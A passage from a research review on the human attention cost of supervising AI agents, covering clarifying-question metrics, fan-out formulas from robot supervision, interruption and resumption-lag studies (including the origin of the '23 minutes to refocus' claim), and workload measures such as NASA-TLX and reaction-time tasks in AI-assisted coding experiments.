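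Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method much closer to Horvitz's rule. The agent listed several things the user might want, estimated how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty, and asked only if the estimate passed a threshold. This didn't lower the attention cost. In a follow-up with three GPT models, agents that combined this method with a question limit asked about as often as agents with the limit alone, but earned 4.6 fewer reward points at equal attention cost.

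The likely reason is that the agents' estimates were poor. Among the questions the method approved, the agent's estimate of a question's worth didn't correlate with the judge's score. This shows that the rule helps little when an agent can't tell which answers matter. It doesn't refute the rule, because Zhang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the method, and reducing uncertainty isn't the same as improving the result.

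A simpler check worked better. Before asking a question, the agent compared it with a record of everything the user had said and its tools had found. This cut attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions with a value score of 4 or below and only 5% of those with a score of 8 or above. A version without lasting memory slightly lowered reward at the same attention cost.

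Models also differed greatly in how much they gained from each question. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 reward points compared with asking none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A strict limit on questions makes sense for GPT-4.1, but it could easily prevent GPT-6 Astra from asking a useful question.

In the shopping tasks, agents often asked too few questions. Even with no limit on questions, they discovered only 31% of the customer's unstated requirements. Attention cost doesn't include questions the agent should have asked but didn't, so an agent can keep this cost low by ignoring what the customer wants. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of requirements discovered alongside the value of the questions.

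Results were weaker outside customer service. In research tasks, where the user held 2 to 20 hidden clues, limits of one to eight questions cut attention cost by 16% but lowered reward by 3.1 points. At the researchers' illustrative value of λ, users would have been no better off than with unlimited questions.

### Does the price match what people feel?

Zhang and colleagues checked their attention cost against human judgment. Two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and a similar length, but their attention costs differed by at least half a unit. On these pairs, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost in 75% of the answers that weren't ties. An interaction count would match their choices only 50% of the time, the same as chance, because the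 counts were equal.

Nearly all of this agreement came from the penalty for avoidable questions. The value score alone matched the annotators' choices 74% of the time, and adding readability raised this by only about one percentage point. The number of words in the questions matched their choices 57% of the time, little better than chance. Needless questions apparently bothered the annotators much more than long ones did.

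In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. Annotators said that conversation's questions were more of a burden in 91% of answers, but they found the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%. This is useful evidence against relying on question counts, though it comes from just two people and a selected set of conversations.

The annotators were also reading finished transcripts, so they could notice that a question was pointless, but it never interrupted their own work. Their answers may partly measure irritation on the customer's behalf. The simulated customers had no other task to return to either.

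The formula used by Zhang and colleagues therefore doesn't account for timing or for switching between tasks. In the invoice example, the same interruption cost the developer $1 between steps and $7 in the middle of the bug report, but the formula would assign a question the same cost at either moment. The two approaches could be combined by adding a term to the formula that depends on what the person is doing. Someone would first have to measure how many of the formula's units of attention cost equal a lost minute of concentration.

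The behavior of the simulated customers also affected the results. In a smaller test with a limit of one question, the memory check raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know which kind of customer is more realistic.

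### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many people want to run several agents at once, so the price of attention also depends on what the other agents need. Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. Fan-out is the number of agents or robots that one person can keep working at once, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), derive it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot continues to perform acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then spends getting it back on track. Each robot takes up a fraction of the person's time:

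attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot needs a fifth of a person's time, the person can manage five, so fan-out is one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the attention demand is 3/15, or 20%. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5, because the person has time to help four other agents while the first one works.

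With five agents, however, the person has no free time. The schedule works only if each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If two agents stop at the same time, one has to wait.

Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction to take longer as the number of robots grew. The person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express the plan as a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. They considered understanding the new robot's situation "probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out".

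They also recognized that interaction time is hard to measure, because most of the effort is mental and an observer can't tell whether someone is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Their solution was to give a person too many robots to handle, count how many stay active on average, and solve the formula for interaction time. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) developed this approach further, replacing neglect time with the time a robot stays active.

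The backwards calculation could reveal effort that an agent's log misses. Suppose each agent runs for 12 minutes at a time and its log shows three minutes of interaction, which gives a fan-out of 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five agents. If a person can keep only 3.4 agents going, the implied interaction time is 12 ÷ (3.4 − 1), or five minutes. The two minutes missing from the log might be the time the person needs to remember what each agent was doing.

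A later version of the formula, from Cummings and colleagues, adds the time a robot spends waiting because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Two minutes of waiting reduces fan-out as much as two minutes of recovering context. If both happen, fan-out falls to 12/7 + 1, or about 2.7.

### Testing fan-out

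*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared these formulas with what people could do. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for inspecting a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside.

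Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the improvement stopped. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best number was between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot matters compared with a collected object. For AI agents, the equivalent choice is how many extra errors to accept in return for more finished work.

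The original formula predicted a different fan-out for each team size. With only a few robots, participants had time to micromanage them and often stepped in before a robot needed help. This shortened the measured neglect time, so the formula predicted a low fan-out. With more robots, participants left each one alone for longer and the predicted fan-out rose. Someone who used the formula after watching a person with two robots would therefore have underestimated how many robots that person could manage.

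The version with waiting time gave more consistent predictions, but they were too low. One reason may be that it counts waiting as time taken from the person, who is often helping another robot during the wait. The other two methods compared did not consistently predict the right number either. Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, and neither version of the fan-out formula accounts for this.

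Other studies' estimates of how many machines one person can control vary with how much the machines do for themselves. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews research on people who control several drones or missiles. One study suggested that a person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. Another estimated a limit of five combat drones on a demanding mission, and a third found that people could handle up to 12 missiles that did their own flying and navigation.

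Some of the extra capacity may come from checking less, which a count of drones per operator would not show. In one experiment in the review, drones proposed plans and operators approved or rejected them. The operators became used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and attacks on things that weren't targets increased with more automation.

### From robots to AI agents

The formula is easy to apply to AI agents but easy to misuse. In the invoice example, the agent worked alone for 18 minutes and then asked a question that took the developer four minutes to answer. Those durations alone give a fan-out of 18/4 + 1 = 5.5. But she also spent ten minutes writing the request, a minute or two on the permission prompt and about 26 minutes checking the result. If all of that counts as interaction, she spent about 42 minutes of her hour on the agent, and the fan-out is 18/42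 + 1, or about 1.4, which means she could not have supervised even two such agents with the same care.

The formula also assumes that the agents are alike and that their tasks are independent. Two coding agents that edit the same program can undo each other's work, and the person then has to resolve the conflict as well as supervise each agent. Because the formula uses averages, it doesn't show when one agent needs help every two minutes while the rest work for half an hour without any. It also leaves out fatigue, so it predicts the same fan-out for the first hour of the day as for the eighth.

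A high fan-out doesn't always mean a better agent. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, a coding agent that takes 24 minutes to do 12 minutes' work would appear to let one person supervise more agents, but total output might not improve.

Neglect time is harder to define for an AI agent than for a robot. The simplest robot in Olsen and Goodrich's examples stops when it reaches a tree, so anyone watching can see when it needs help. A coding agent that has misunderstood the request may keep writing code for another 20 minutes. Its log would show a long period of independent work, although its useful neglect time ended when it made the mistake. To measure that time correctly, someone has to check the work and find when it went wrong.

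## Laboratory experiments on interruption and task switching

A person can approve a permission prompt in two seconds but lose much more time finding their place in their previous task. The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the original task. An agent's log doesn't show this lag because that first action usually happens in another program. Psychologists were studying interruptions decades before AI agents existed, and their experiments help explain why people lose this time.

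### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention such as "find out why the March total is wrong" as an ordinary memory. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps its goals in a stack, so that when a person finishes the top one, the next is ready and waiting. In Altmann and Trafton's model, goals compete instead. The most active one directs what the person does next, and activation fades with time:

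activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. The model assumes that someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second.

Suppose a developer spends two seconds rehearsing her next step. That gives 20 retrievals and an activation of ln(20 ÷ √2), or about 2.65. Then a permission prompt appears, and she spends two seconds rehearsing the goal of checking it. The new goal is now at 2.65 and the old one has fallen to 2.30. If she thinks of neither for the next ten seconds, the new goal falls to 1.75 and the old one to 1.68. The new goal is still more active, so when she asks herself what she was doing, she thinks of the prompt.

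Activation also fluctuates at random, so the old goal will sometimes be the most active by chance. Otherwise she needs a cue, which is anything that makes the goal more active because she associates the two. The association forms when she has the cue and the goal in mind together, so the cue has to be present before she leaves the task as well as when she returns. A half-typed line of code can work if she was looking at it when the prompt arrived. A file she has had open all day is a poor cue because she also associates it with many other things.

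Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and often have to postpone one move until they have made others. Their simulation reproduced people's timing and errors well. But the puzzle's goals last only seconds, so the formula explains why a short interruption can displace a goal but can't predict how many minutes a programmer will need to resume work.

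### A few seconds are enough

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still harm performance. In the experiment, 300 students did a task with seven steps in a fixed order. The steps' initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about the characters on the screen, such as whether one was red or yellow, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About once every six steps, the task disappeared and the student had to type a short code before continuing.

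When students were interrupted to type a four-character code, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they did the wrong step next 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Two-character codes took 2.8 seconds, and the error rate still rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. These shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so memory fading over time can't be the whole explanation.

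The students made no more mistakes than usual within the step they had chosen, which suggests that they had lost their place but not their concentration. Their first step after the longer interruptions took only slightly longer, 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73. The shorter interruptions, of 2.8 seconds, caused no measurable delay, so they would have seemed harmless if resumption lag had been the only measure.

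Most earlier experiments had found the opposite, that people resumed a task more slowly after an interruption but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the displays in those experiments held more information, so people could take the time to work out where they had left off. A developer who can see her code probably loses time in the same way. If she is working through a series of manual tests from memory, she is more likely to repeat or skip one.

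Longer interruptions generally disrupt people more. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to recover their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. A prompt that requires someone to interpret an unfamiliar command may therefore delay their return to work more than a simple question would, even if both take the same time to answer.

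### Between tasks or in the middle of one

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) varied only the timing of interruptions. Fifty people each did 18 short main tasks, such as adding four numbers or counting how often a word appeared in a table. They also did 12 side tasks of about 20 seconds, either choosing a title for a news summary or deciding whether to buy or sell shares. For half the participants, the side task covered the screen about halfway through a main task. The others got it between main tasks.

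In the mid-task group, interrupted tasks took 3% to 27% longer than uninterrupted ones, excluding the time spent on the side task. Interruption increased the time for counting words from 15.3 to 19.3 seconds and for adding numbers from 31.5 to 39.1 seconds. Reading slowed by only 7%, although participants ranked it as the second-hardest task. One possible reason is that a half-read passage stays on the screen as a cue, whereas people have to remember a running total. Side tasks that arrived between main tasks caused no measurable slowdown.

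The paper's abstract presents the 3% to 27% range as a difference between the two groups, but the range comes from comparing tasks within the mid-task group. The two groups' average completion times did not differ significantly, probably because people vary so much in speed.

The groups did differ clearly in accuracy, with the mid-task group making about 0.22 errors per task and the other group 0.11. Surprisingly, the mid-task group's errors were no more common on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If that is right, a developer who expects a prompt at any moment may make more mistakes even when the agent isn't interrupting, and nothing in the log would connect those mistakes to the agent.

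Participants in the mid-task group also found the side tasks more annoying, and their anxiety rose by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80 over the session, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They completed the side tasks about 15% faster, though the difference was only marginally significant. Bailey and Konstan think these participants were hurrying to get back to the main task. The side tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether hurrying made people's decisions worse. In oversight, the side task is the safety check, and an overseer who rushes it may approve something harmful.

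### Faster work and more stress

People can also make up for interruptions by working faster. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager with a backlog of email. They answered 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The questions were about personnel in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

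| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People appear to have spent over two minutes less on the work in each round when they were interrupted. This is partly because they wrote shorter emails, and Mark and colleagues suggest that they also sped up because they expected to lose time. Their ratings on a modified version of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire show that this faster work was harder on them. Someone who tested a new agent only by how quickly developers finished their other work could conclude that its prompts were helpful, even if they made that work more taxing.

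The finding that quality didn't suffer is less secure, because the errors counted were mainly misspellings and typos. A neatly typed email with the wrong answer would have passed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research from George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the quality of people's work. But *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that interruptions did not make people's choices worse overall, perhaps because people remembered enough of what they had learned before the break.

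### Attention left on the previous task

An interruption can also affect the task a person switches to. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments in which people had difficulty moving their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. Leroy calls the attention that stays on the unfinished task "attention residue".

Finishing the first task did not always prevent worse performance on the next one. In one experiment, participants did a word task and then appraised CVs. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, those who finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than those who had not finished it and those who had finished it without time pressure. Leroy suggests that completing a task against a deadline makes people more confident that it is really done.

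An overseer who leaves a half-solved bug to review an agent's command is like Leroy's participants with an unfinished word task. The review may suffer because part of the overseer's attention is still on the bug. Resumption lag does not include this loss either, because it starts only after the review ends.

### From seconds to minutes

Interrupted tasks in Bailey and Konstan's laboratory took a few seconds longer on average. The delay is much longer in an office, mainly because people don't return to the task right away. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded which windows 27 people at their company used over two weeks, for a total of 2,267 hours.

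After an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other programs before reopening any of the windows they had left. When they had responded to the alert immediately, they took another 16 and a half minutes to resume the original task. For instant messages, the two stages took about 8 and 11 minutes. More than two hours after 27% of alerts, people still hadn't resumed work in the window they had been using just before.

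A two-second approval can delay a developer's work by minutes in the same way. The developer opens the agent's window, approves the command, notices a message from a colleague and follows its link to a document that needs a comment. The agent caused the first switch, but most of the delay comes from the later ones.

Not all of this time is wasted, because people have to answer their email eventually. Iqbal and Horvitz also had no comparable period without alerts, so they couldn't show how often the same people would have left their tasks anyway.

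There is some evidence that cues matter in ordinary work. People took longer to return to a window when less than a quarter of it was visible than when more than three-quarters was. This fits the memory-for-goals account, but people may also have returned sooner to the more visible windows because they tend to keep their most important work in view.

### Where "23 minutes to refocus" comes from

The paper on the 2008 email experiment contains no finding that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, though the claim is popular. UC Irvine's website, for example, summarizes a *Forbes* article as saying that Gloria Mark, who researches attention at the university, found it takes "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus". NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) describes a search for the claim's source that led to the 2008 paper. The closest number in that paper is 22.77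 minutes, which is how long people took to answer 12 emails without interruption.

In an interview with Gallup about shadowing 36 office workers for three days, Mark said they resumed 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a closely related paper, gives an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds for 24 workers. Both figures measure how long people took to return to the interrupted work, and the workers usually worked on about two other things in between.

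The average also doesn't represent a typical interruption well. In the 2005 paper, the standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so some very long gaps must have raised the average. The calculation excludes work that people didn't resume that day.

Early coverage described the finding correctly. In *The interrupted life*, Taylor (2005) quotes a *New York Times Magazine* article in which workers took an average of 25 minutes "to return to that task". Later accounts described this as the time needed to regain focus. Mark's own explanation has stayed close to the paper. She told Capuano, the host of a UC Irvine podcast, that people take about 25 and a half minutes to pick up the original project and work on other projects in between.

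The research supports the claim that interrupted office work often sits untouched for a long time, but it doesn't measure how long people need to concentrate again. Multiplying the number of prompts from an agent by 23 minutes would give absurd results, since ten prompts in an hour would add up to nearly four hours of lost time.

### What two identical counts can hide

Each row of this table describes two ways an agent could interrupt a developer once. An interaction count treats them as equal.

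| What differs | Probably less disruptive | Probably more disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | She has just finished the bug report | She is adding up figures in her head |
| Length and complexity | "Run the tests?" | A long command with unfamiliar options |
| Similarity to her current task | She is already reading the agent's code | She is working on another customer's problem |
| Warning | A small icon appears a few seconds before | A window suddenly covers her work |
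| Chance to leave a cue | She can finish the line or write a note | She has to respond at once |

The evidence is mixed on whether interruptions are less disruptive when they relate to the current task. The office workers in the 2005 study said that interruptions about their current work could be helpful, while those about something else were disruptive. But in the 2008 email experiment, related questions took up about as much of people's time as unrelated ones. A related question may feel less disruptive without saving any time.

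Warnings help people handle interruptions by giving them time to prepare. In laboratory tests, people who had eight seconds' notice of an interruption resumed their task faster than people who had none, although those without notice improved with practice. Iqbal and Horvitz saw a similar effect in the workplace. When people put off answering an email alert, they finished 1.17 paragraphs a minute between the alert and the switch, compared with 0.78 before the alert.

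People can also make their own cues. The University of Washington describes Leroy and Glomb's "ready-to-resume plan", in which a person takes about a minute to write down where they stopped and what remains to be done. This makes sense before reviewing an hour of an agent's work, but the note would take far longer than the interruption if the person only had to give a two-second approval.

### From interruptions to AI agents

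In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) tested a coding assistant that could offer help without being asked. Eighteen participants used three versions of it. The first waited for a prompt, the second stepped in based on what the person was doing in the editor, and the third also showed its presence and the context of its suggestions. Participants worked more efficiently when the assistant stepped in without being asked, but it also disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's presence and context reduced the disruption.

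This is what the older research on warnings and cues would predict, though the study was small and didn't test those explanations separately. The study also shows that an assistant can be both useful and disruptive, so fewer interruptions won't always be better. However, the assistant's suggestions concerned code the participants were writing themselves, whereas an agent that has been working alone for 18 minutes is more likely to interrupt an unrelated task.

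The basic memory problem should be much the same whether a supervisor, an email alert or an AI agent causes the interruption. But unlike most laboratory participants, who had to respond immediately, people overseeing agents can finish a thought first. That should make it easier to resume their own work, but the agent may sit idle in the meantime.

A developer who oversees an agent while working on a bug report has two tasks to remember. The bug report doesn't change while she is away from it, but the agent may have rewritten the files she was relying on to remember what she had asked for. Classic interruption experiments mostly measure how long people take to resume a task that hasn't changed, so they may underestimate how long it takes to catch up with an agent.

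The biggest difference is that waiting for an agent encourages people to switch tasks by choice. Choosing to switch doesn't necessarily make it easier to come back. In the 2005 office study, about half of interruptions were self-initiated, and people took an average of 29 minutes to resume the work after these, compared with 22.5 minutes after outside interruptions. This difference was only marginally significant, and some people may have stopped because they needed a break. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people who waited for a convenient moment to answer an email alert took about as long to resume their work as those who answered immediately.

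Any measure that starts timing at an agent's prompt misses these voluntary switches. A developer running three agents may lose her place several times before any of them asks her a question. Voluntary switches also make it unclear which task is the main one. If she starts a bug report while an agent runs, she has already interrupted her supervision of the agent by the time its question interrupts the report.

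## Measuring mental effort by questionnaire, reaction time and body signals

Two developers can spend the same 26 minutes checking an agent's code and return to their other work equally fast, yet one may have had to think harder. To estimate mental workload, researchers ask people to rate it, measure how much their responses to a small second task slow down, or record signals from the brain, heart, skin and eyes. These methods can give conflicting results, as they did in a 2026 experiment on reading code with an AI assistant.

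### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The ratings and weights below are made-up examples for the invoice developer's 26 minutes of checking.

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
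|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and remembering the task took | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed they felt | 50 | 3 |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 35 | 1 |

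The weights come from a second step in the original procedure. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the developer picks the one that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it.

weighted score = Σ (rating × weight) ÷ 15 = 925 ÷ 15 ≈ 62

raw score = Σ ratings ÷ 6 = 270 ÷ 6 = 45

Her raw score is lower partly because it includes physical demand, which is close to zero in most computer work. Most researchers now skip the weights because the extra step takes time and has no clear benefit, according to *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026). Some add up the six ratings instead of averaging them, so a score of 270 in one study can mean the same as 45 in another.

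The questionnaire can detect burdens that counting interactions would miss. In one experiment by Kuo and colleagues, 54 people solved mysteries by asking a chatbot for files. In one version, the chatbot restated each request, summarized the file it had just shown and kept inviting the person to continue. People only had to read past this padding, but their average workload score rose from 46 to 52 out of 100.

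A single score is hard to interpret on its own because there is no agreed threshold for overload, and one person may give a 60 where another gives a 40. Many studies therefore have the same people try each version of a system. The six scales also tend to rise and fall together. Hart wrote that they all measure "some aspect of the same underlying entity", so differences on five scales aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

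An average can also hide why a task was hard. Someone who approves forty permission prompts in a hurry might give ratings of 25, 25, 80, 40, 40 and 60. Their raw score would be 45, the same as the developer's, but they were rushed and annoyed while she was thinking hard. Researchers who want to improve an agent need the separate ratings to tell these cases apart.

The performance scale causes a problem in oversight because people rate how well they think they did, and an overseer who misses a fault usually doesn't know it. If the developer learned that her invoices had no tax line, she might change her performance rating from 30 to 90, which would raise her raw score from 45 to 55. Careless checking can therefore lower the score because nobody has found the mistake yet.

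### Comparing ways to give feedback

Zhou and colleagues didn't test their claim that comparing options is easier than writing out requirements. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) used the NASA-TLX to test a similar idea with an assistive robot. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of the robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing.

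Each person gave this feedback in three ways. They chose a level for each setting on a questionnaire, which took an average of 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Speaking or writing freely took 6 minutes and 16 seconds, and the answers averaged 73 words. They also chose between pairs of robot behaviors. A full set would have required 153 choices, but participants had made about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

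People rated free feedback as less burdensome than pairwise choices on every NASA-TLX scale. But the two methods also differed in length and in the number of judgments, so the ratings don't show that a sentence of feedback is easier to give than a choice. At about 44 seconds per choice, people could have made only eight or nine choices in the time they took to give free feedback. To separate the effect of the format from that of the amount of work, the researchers would also have needed to test a short set of comparisons.

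The questionnaire is a fairer comparison because it took a similar amount of time. Free feedback took two minutes longer, but people rated it lower on mental and physical demand and thought they had done better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free feedback, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was exhausted from doing the pairwise choices just before. With ten people, one tired participant can change the result. Many of them also had severe physical impairments, so each extra response was probably more tiring for them than a mouse click is for a developer.

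Answering more questions can make a task feel easier. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested a coding assistant that asked people about examples before showing them any code. If someone wanted code to recognize two lowercase words joined by an underscore, the assistant might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. It then discarded the programs whose output didn't match the answer. The 15 programmers in the study reported less cognitive load with these questions than with an ordinary assistant and judged the generated code more accurately.

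All of these results depend on people noticing how hard they are working and remembering it afterwards.

### Why slower reactions show workload

A detection-response task measures workload while the person is still working. A small motor on the person's shoulder or arm buzzes every three to five seconds, and they press a button on their finger or thumb as soon as they feel it. Responding takes a little attention, so when the main task is using most of the person's attention, they respond slightly later or not at all.

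The method comes from research on distracted driving and has an international standard, ISO 17488. Researchers discard responses faster than a tenth of a second, which are probably accidental, and count anything later than two and a half seconds as a miss. A buzz works better than a light or a sound for someone reading code, because it doesn't take their eyes off the code or interrupt a conversation. With a buzz every four seconds, five minutes of reading produces about 75 reaction times, compared with one set of ratings from a questionnaire.

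The second task can itself make the main task harder, as Kuo and colleagues note. Comparisons still work if everyone has the same buzzer in every condition, but overall workload may be higher than in ordinary work. Slow responses also don't show what the person was thinking about, since a developer may press the button late because she is puzzling over a bug or because she is worrying about her rent.

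An 11% slowdown in responses is evidence that people had less attention to spare, but it doesn't mean they did 11% more mental work. If a response normally takes 400 milliseconds, the slowdown is about 45 milliseconds.

### Reading code with an AI assistant

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* used this method with 20 students from Java courses at Colorado State University. Each student read six pieces of code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length, they could ask the Gemini chatbot about the code, using a browser on a second monitor, and they read the other piece without help. They then took a four-question quiz with the code still visible but without the chatbot, and filled in the NASA-TLX and a one-question rating of difficulty.

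| Measure | With AI, compared with reading alone |
|---|---|
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time in the quiz, after the AI was gone | 6.93% slower |
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Buzzes answered | 93%, against 97% |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22, against 3.23 |
| NASA-TLX | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |
| One-question difficulty rating | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

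Students with the chatbot reacted more slowly and missed more than twice as many buzzes. The reaction times leave out the misses, so they may understate the difference. Quiz scores didn't show that these students learned more about the code, but about half of all quizzes had perfect scores, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. A harder quiz might have shown that the extra effort was worthwhile, and the paper acknowledges that higher workload sometimes just means people are more engaged.

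The slower reactions in the quiz are the most interesting result, because any extra workload from operating the chatbot should have ended once the chatbot was gone. The paper suggests that students who had help built a weaker understanding of the code and had to make up for it later. This fits what some of them wrote. About a quarter had let the AI's explanations replace reading the code, and one "almost exclusively" read the chatbot's output. But the paper doesn't report whether these students slowed down the most in the quiz.

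The experimenters removed the periods when students were typing to the chatbot, about 2.6% of all observations, because typing makes it hard to press a button worn on the thumb. Keeping them would have raised the overall slowdown from 11.2% to 13.5%. Removing them was sensible, but it also excluded some of the work of using an AI, since people think about how to phrase a question while they type it. The experimenters marked the typing periods by hand, so some responses made as a student reached for the keyboard may remain. The quiz result doesn't have this problem because nobody typed in either condition.

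Twenty students are enough to detect a moderate average slowdown, but not to show who is affected. The finding that the slowdown was similar at every level of experience is especially uncertain, because only one student had less than a year of Java experience and only three had five years or more. The statistical model allows for differences in students' normal speed but assumes that the AI slowed them all by the same proportion. If the AI slowed some students a lot and others not at all, the result is less certain than the very small p-value suggests.

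### Did the students fail to notice?

The paper concludes that the students didn't notice how much harder they were working. That may be right, but the questionnaires were much less sensitive than the reaction-time measure and could easily have missed a small increase in perceived workload. The reaction-time analysis used 8,048 responses, while the questionnaires gave at most 60 scores for each condition. The researchers calculated that their design could reliably detect a 6% change in reaction time, but they made no such calculation for the NASA-TLX.

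Students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which they took without AI in both conditions, so some may have been rating the quiz more than the reading. The difference in reaction times between the conditions was smaller during the quiz than during the reading. A second questionnaire between the reading and the quiz would have been a fairer test.

Still, the result fits a long history of disagreement between workload measures. Yeh and Wickens described this "dissociation" between subjective ratings and performance in 1988. They argued that ratings mostly reflect how much effort people invest and how many things they have to keep in mind, while performance suffers most when two tasks compete for the same mental resources. People who work harder to maintain their performance can therefore report a higher workload without performing any worse. This happened in the 2008 email experiment,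 where interruptions left people more stressed but not slower.

The students showed the opposite pattern, with slower reactions but steady ratings. By Yeh and Wickens's account, keeping track of a chatbot as well as the code should have raised the ratings, if anything. Their work gives good reason to expect measures to disagree, but it doesn't explain this disagreement. Perhaps a fluent explanation makes code feel easy to understand, which would offset the strain of reading two things at once.

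The result also may not apply to someone overseeing an agent. The students asked a chatbot about short, finished programs that they hadn't requested and wouldn't have to maintain. The chatbot couldn't change files or run commands, and the experimenters didn't plant mistakes for the students to find. Like the students, an overseer has to compare an explanation with the code, and the result is probably most relevant to that task. But the alternative to using an agent is usually writing the code oneself, and the experiment didn't measure how demanding that would have been.

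### The work of checking AI-written code

*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of using the same language model. Sixty people worked on three Python programming tasks, using suggestions inside the editor, a chat window, a structured form for prompts, or no AI. With AI help, people finished faster, wrote more correct programs and had a lower workload, but they also had to check and repair what the AI wrote.

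To measure that checking, the researchers combined five things that they could observe without a questionnaire or a buzzer:

- how often the code failed
- how long people took to run it for the first time
- how much code they rewrote
- how often they paused
- how often they switched between windows or activities

The combined index, called "verification load", varied with task difficulty and across the three ways of using the AI. It statistically accounted for part of the increase in people's stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

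An index like this is attractive for studying AI agents because much of it could come from an ordinary recording of someone's editor. But pauses are as ambiguous here as in an agent's log, and code can fail either because the AI wrote it badly or because the person never read it. Difficult code would also raise both the index and people's stress, so a link between the two doesn't prove that checking wears people out. An overseer who accepts everything would presumably have a low verification load, a weakness the index shares with time and ratings.

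Participants in the experiment couldn't use tools that act on their own or read a whole codebase, so they weren't supervising agents. Most took part in only one session. Surveys of fatigue at work cover longer periods, but they rely on memory even more than the NASA-TLX does.

### Signals from the body

Sensors can record body signals continuously without the person having to do anything. But no body signal responds only to mental effort.

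| Signal | What researchers usually expect when thinking gets harder | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
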